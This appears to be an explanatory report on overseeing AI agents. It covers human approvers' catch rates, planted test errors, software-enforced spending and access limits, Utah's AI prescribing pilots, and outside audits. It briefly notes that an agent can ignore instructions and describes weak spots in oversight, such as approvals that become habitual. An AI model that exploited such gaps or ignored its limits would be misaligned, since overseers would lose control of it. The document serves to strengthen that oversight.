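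Approval also becomes habitual. In interviews Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, one participant described checking a system's work at first, then stopping once it seemed to be doing well. In the experiment, participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The 11 cases involved only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Overall, the catch rate was 40% for participants who had already seen a visible failure and 39% for those who hadn't, so any extra alertness did not last long.

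The 39% catch rate may be too high or too low for other work. It ranged from 8% on one task in the experiment to 75% on another. Two-thirds of the tasks contained a defect, but someone who approves bookings by an agent with a 1% error rate sees 99 correct ones for each wrong one and may grow less attentive. However, comparing a ticket with a request is easier than finding a fault in code.

The value of approval depends largely on what share of wrong bookings the approver catches. Suppose each check costs $3, as in the break-even examples. If the approver catches 80% of wrong bookings, delegating the $2,000 booking pays as long as the agent's error rate is below 2.75%. If the approver catches only 39%, the limit falls to 0.9%, barely above the 0.7% limit for an agent that nobody checks. The company would then need 329 error-free shadow runs, instead of 108, before letting the agent buy these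 tickets with approval.

### Testing the approvers

A company can measure how often its approvers catch errors by planting some. Hsu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding wrong but harmless proposals to the approver's normal work, with software that blocks any that the approver accepts. For a booking agent, someone could take a correct order and change the return airport, the date or the number of bags. For a coding agent, an engineer could add a known fault to a working change.

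If an approver catches 14 planted errors out of 14, the company can be 95% confident that the true catch rate for such errors is at least 80%. If the approver misses one, reaching the same confidence takes 21 catches out of 22. An agency that handles 40 bookings a day and plants one error in every 50 approvals would need about 18 working days to plant 14. Planting errors more often would give a faster result but also keep approvers unusually alert, so the measured catch rate might be too high. Planting obvious errors would also inflate the rate. Hsu and colleagues list as an open question whether such tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in real work, and they call for protections against using the results to punish staff.

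The approval log gives further evidence. If shadow runs put an agent's error rate at 2%, approvers who catch 80% of mistakes should reject about eight of every 500 proposals. A log with no rejections would mean that the agent had suddenly improved or, more likely, that people were approving proposals without checking them. Hsu and colleagues would also look at how long each approval takes and how often people edit a proposal. If the log shows that people accept proposals automatically, they classify the agent as one that handles the whole task and asks for help only when it needs it, because that is how it operates in practice.

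Feedback may help approvers catch silent defects. In the experiment, participants' catch rate for these defects rose from 28% to 51% after they saw the results of their first three tasks, although practice may explain part of the gain. For a booking, the approval screen should take the route, date, price and fare conditions directly from the airline's offer. For a deletion, it should name the exact database that would be deleted.

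Approvers will probably also do better with fewer, well-chosen cases. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of tasks for one system and 29.6% for the other, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 tasks. Such differences can arise when one system's confidence better predicts its mistakes.

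*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its output alone, and that they need to supervise it while it works. That makes sense for a long coding task, where an engineer can correct a wrong plan before the agent writes a thousand lines. Supervising a booking agent would remove most of its benefit, since watching it work could take as long as making the booking.

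### Spending and access limits

A spending limit can replace much of the approver's work. If the $500 prepaid card caps the whole loss, the company can tolerate about the same agent error rate as with an approver who catches 80% of errors on the $2,000 booking, and the card requires no staff time per booking. The company still needs approval for tickets that cost more than the card's limit.

The company should also limit how much the agent can do before someone checks its work. If the booking agent can buy at most 20 refundable tickets a day for up to $500 each, a misread fare rule can cost no more than $10,000 in fares before staff check the tickets that evening.

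The coding agent's equivalent is permission to merge changes to a few low-risk parts of the code and release them to 1% of users, with an automatic rollback to the old version if errors rise. The most important check before granting this permission is whether the rollback works. In the earlier example, the break-even error rate for a bug fix was 25% with a tested rollback and 1% without one. If the agent gets 15 of 100 fixes wrong, the upper bound on its error rate is about 22%, which is low enough for the limited release but far too high without a rollback.

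Software has to enforce these limits, since an agent can ignore an instruction. The coding agent's login should be unable to delete live data, read stored passwords or change the rule that requires approval for other merges. An auditor can test this by asking the agent to do each forbidden action in the copy, then attempting the same action directly with the agent's login. If the agent refuses but the direct attempt succeeds, the software isn't enforcing the limit.

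### Unattended action and monitoring

A good record on refundable tickets doesn't qualify an agent to buy non-refundable ones, because the requests and fare rules may differ. The company needs 427 flawless proposals for non-refundable tickets, or 676 with one error. It can count both shadow runs and bookings made under approval if the agent hasn't changed between them. It has to grade the agent's proposals as they were before anyone corrected them, because an approver who catches 80% of the mistakes would make a 2% error rate look like 0.4%.

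Small companies may never collect enough evidence. If 5% of the travel agency's 10,000 annual bookings are non-refundable, reaching 427 of them takes more than ten months, and by then the agent's developer will probably have replaced the model. The agency would do better to keep approving these bookings itself.

Individual shoppers have even less evidence of an agent's reliability. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Bets Shoppers Will Trust AI Agents One Purchase at a Time* (2026) reports that Pablo Fourez, Mastercard's digital chief, expects people to give agents more buying authority as they gain confidence through use. Ten good purchases in a row show only that the error rate is below 26%, so a shopper should raise the spending limit slowly.

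For the coding agent, unattended action means releasing changes to all users without an engineer's approval. Before getting this permission, the agent should complete a series of limited releases in which the rollback works whenever the team needs it and the error rate for ordinary fixes stays below 25%. Changes to login code, payment code and the structure of a live database should still need approval, because a rollback can't undo the worst mistakes there.

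After granting the permission, the company keeps checking a random sample. A company that tolerates a 1% error rate might withdraw the permission when staff find four or more errors in a batch of 100 bookings. An agent that still errs 1% of the time would then fail about 2% of batches, while one whose error rate has risen to 5% would fail 74%. At 20 checks a week, however, each batch takes five weeks, so programs should check every booking daily for problems they can detect, such as duplicate tickets and charges that don't match the fare, while people examine the sample for misunderstood requests. For code, the team can track rollbacks and later repairs to each accepted change.

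### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is using such a sequence in medicine. In October 2026 an AI from Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which it prescribes acne treatments to adults without an office visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the pilot has three stages of physician review, which *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes. In the first, limited to 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before the patient receives it. In the second, which covers 500 patients, the AI prescribes on its own and a doctor reviews its decisions afterwards, each day. In the third, doctors check a weekly sample.

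The pilot also limits what the AI can do. According to ASCO AI in Oncology, it can choose only from preapproved treatments, it cannot prescribe pills, and it does not handle severe acne. These limits reduce the harm from a mistake at every stage, including the last, when doctors see only a sample.

If the doctors find no errors in the first 100 patients' prescriptions, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3%. If they find none for 500 patients in the second stage, it is about 0.6%. Both figures assume that the doctors notice every wrong prescription. If they notice only two in five, about the rate in the programming experiment, the bounds rise to roughly 7% and 1.5%.

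Even 500 flawless results would leave a good deal untested. A harmful mistake that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 61% chance of not appearing among them. If one patient in 100 has another condition that looks like acne, the 500 will include about five such patients, and five correct decisions show only that the error rate for this group is below 45%. A doctor who reviews a prescription on the same day also can't see a reaction that develops weeks later.

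A flawless start is unlikely. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its treatment recommendations in real cases. At 96%, the chance of 100 agreements in a row is less than 2%. Four disagreements in the first 100 patients would put the upper bound on the disagreement rate at about 9%. Some disagreements will be reasonable differences between doctors, so the pilot needs a way to decide which ones count as errors.

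An older Utah pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, shows how hard this is. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) calls for doctors to review renewals beforehand for the first 250 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000, then to review 5–10% of renewals each month. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes a stricter rule, under which doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The stricter rule is a better test because good results with blood pressure drugs are weak evidence of how the AI will handle antidepressants.

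Before launching its prescription refill pilot in Utah, Doctronic told regulators that its AI had matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months of real renewals, doctors agreed with 91% of the AI's decisions to renew. Urgent care is a different task, so the two figures don't prove that the AI got worse, but they show why a test on other work can't replace a test on the work the AI will do.

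When the reviewing doctor wanted more information before renewing, a second doctor looked at the case. A renewal counted as appropriate if either doctor accepted it, which raised the figure to 97%. This method can only increase the score, because no second doctor checked the renewals the first had accepted. A fairer method would give a second doctor a random sample of both groups without revealing the first doctor's opinion.

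After seven months the pilot was still in its first phase, with a doctor checking every case. The agreement's review plan lists what to measure in each phase, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark for moving to the next phase. A company that copies this plan for a booking agent should add a pass mark. Otherwise the agent could gain freedom just by reaching its 251st customer, even if staff had corrected dozens of its earlier bookings.

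### Who should do the audit?

Doctronic's own doctors produced the pilot's early results. These may be accurate, but they are less likely to convince others because the company benefits from good results. The state has since begun an independent review. In April, Utah's medical licensing board called for the programme to be suspended immediately and said it had learned of the partnership only after the launch.

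An agent's developer can test a model on thousands of tasks before releasing it and spread the cost over many customers. But the developer usually doesn't know which instructions, tools and logins each customer will add, or what requests the agent will receive. Hsu and colleagues therefore accept a developer's results as supporting evidence, but their proposed certificate applies to the agent as one company has set it up.

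Only the company that uses the agent can organise shadow runs, because it has the real requests, approval logs and records of what went wrong. But the manager who bought the agent may not want to find that it fails. The company can reduce this conflict of interest by giving the grading to a team that doesn't depend on the project's success.

An outside auditor has less reason to favour the agent and can compare it with agents at other companies. The auditor can also plant errors that the approvers' managers don't know about and check that the company has counted every failed trial. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lets Nolla share de-identified patient data with outside auditors that the state has vetted. It also bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for physical harm caused by the AI, which gives the company a reason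 to want an honest audit.

*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that six US companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Those auditors will examine company-wide risk and will not measure how often an agent makes errors at a particular task.

Certification would turn an audit into a document that other companies can rely on. Hsu and colleagues, writing for the non-profit MLCommons, propose a profile for each agent in financial services. It states how independently the agent works, where it may operate, which actions it may and may not take, and what controls contain it. The profile has three levels of evidence:

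- In an *asserted* profile, the company compiles its own documents and settings, and nobody runs the agent.
- In a *validated* profile, the company tests the agent in its own systems.
- In a *verified* profile, a qualified outside assessor runs those tests and signs the report.

The overall level is the lowest level among the four parts, so thorough testing of the controls cannot make up for missing evidence about human approval. A separate label covers agents that an outside assessor has tested in a shared environment, which allows comparison between companies.

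In one of the proposal's examples, a coding agent may read code, run tests and open proposed changes, but may not merge or release them or read stored passwords. A person must approve every merge. The profile expires after one month, or sooner if the model, tools or controls change materially. The proposal is a working draft, and Hsu and colleagues have not yet settled who would qualify as an assessor or how to prevent conflicts of interest. They have not shown that agents with better profiles cause fewer incidents.

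Cost is a serious objection to outside audits. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that most companies that use an agent cannot afford to test its many possible sequences of actions thoroughly. If an outside audit cost $20,000 and the small travel agency needed a new one every month, it would pay $240,000 a year to protect savings of $140,000. The agency could afford an annual audit, but the agent might change several times between audits.

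It is also difficult to decide how much an auditor should see. An auditor who sees only test results has to trust the company's choice of tasks, but real requests and logs expose customers' travel plans or a company's private code. Hsu and colleagues suggest that the auditor could work on the company's premises. Removing names from booking records helps protect customers, but the auditor then can't check whether the name on a ticket matches the passport.

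Fast model updates are the hardest problem, because an audit that takes six weeks may cover a model that the developer has already replaced. If the developer still offers the audited version, a company can keep using it until the new one passes. The outside auditor can also check the company's test method and graders once a year, let the company rerun the tests after each update, and inspect a random sample of those reruns.

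A model update can change an agent's error rate, but it doesn't change the limits that software places on the agent. A new model may misread more fare rules, for example, but the limit on its card still holds. Hsu and colleagues apply this idea to platforms on which a company builds many agents. An assessor would verify the platform's limits once, and each agent's profile would refer to that result, so the company would need to retest only the agent's own work after a model update. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that a fault in the platform's limits would invalidate the profile of every agent that depends on them.
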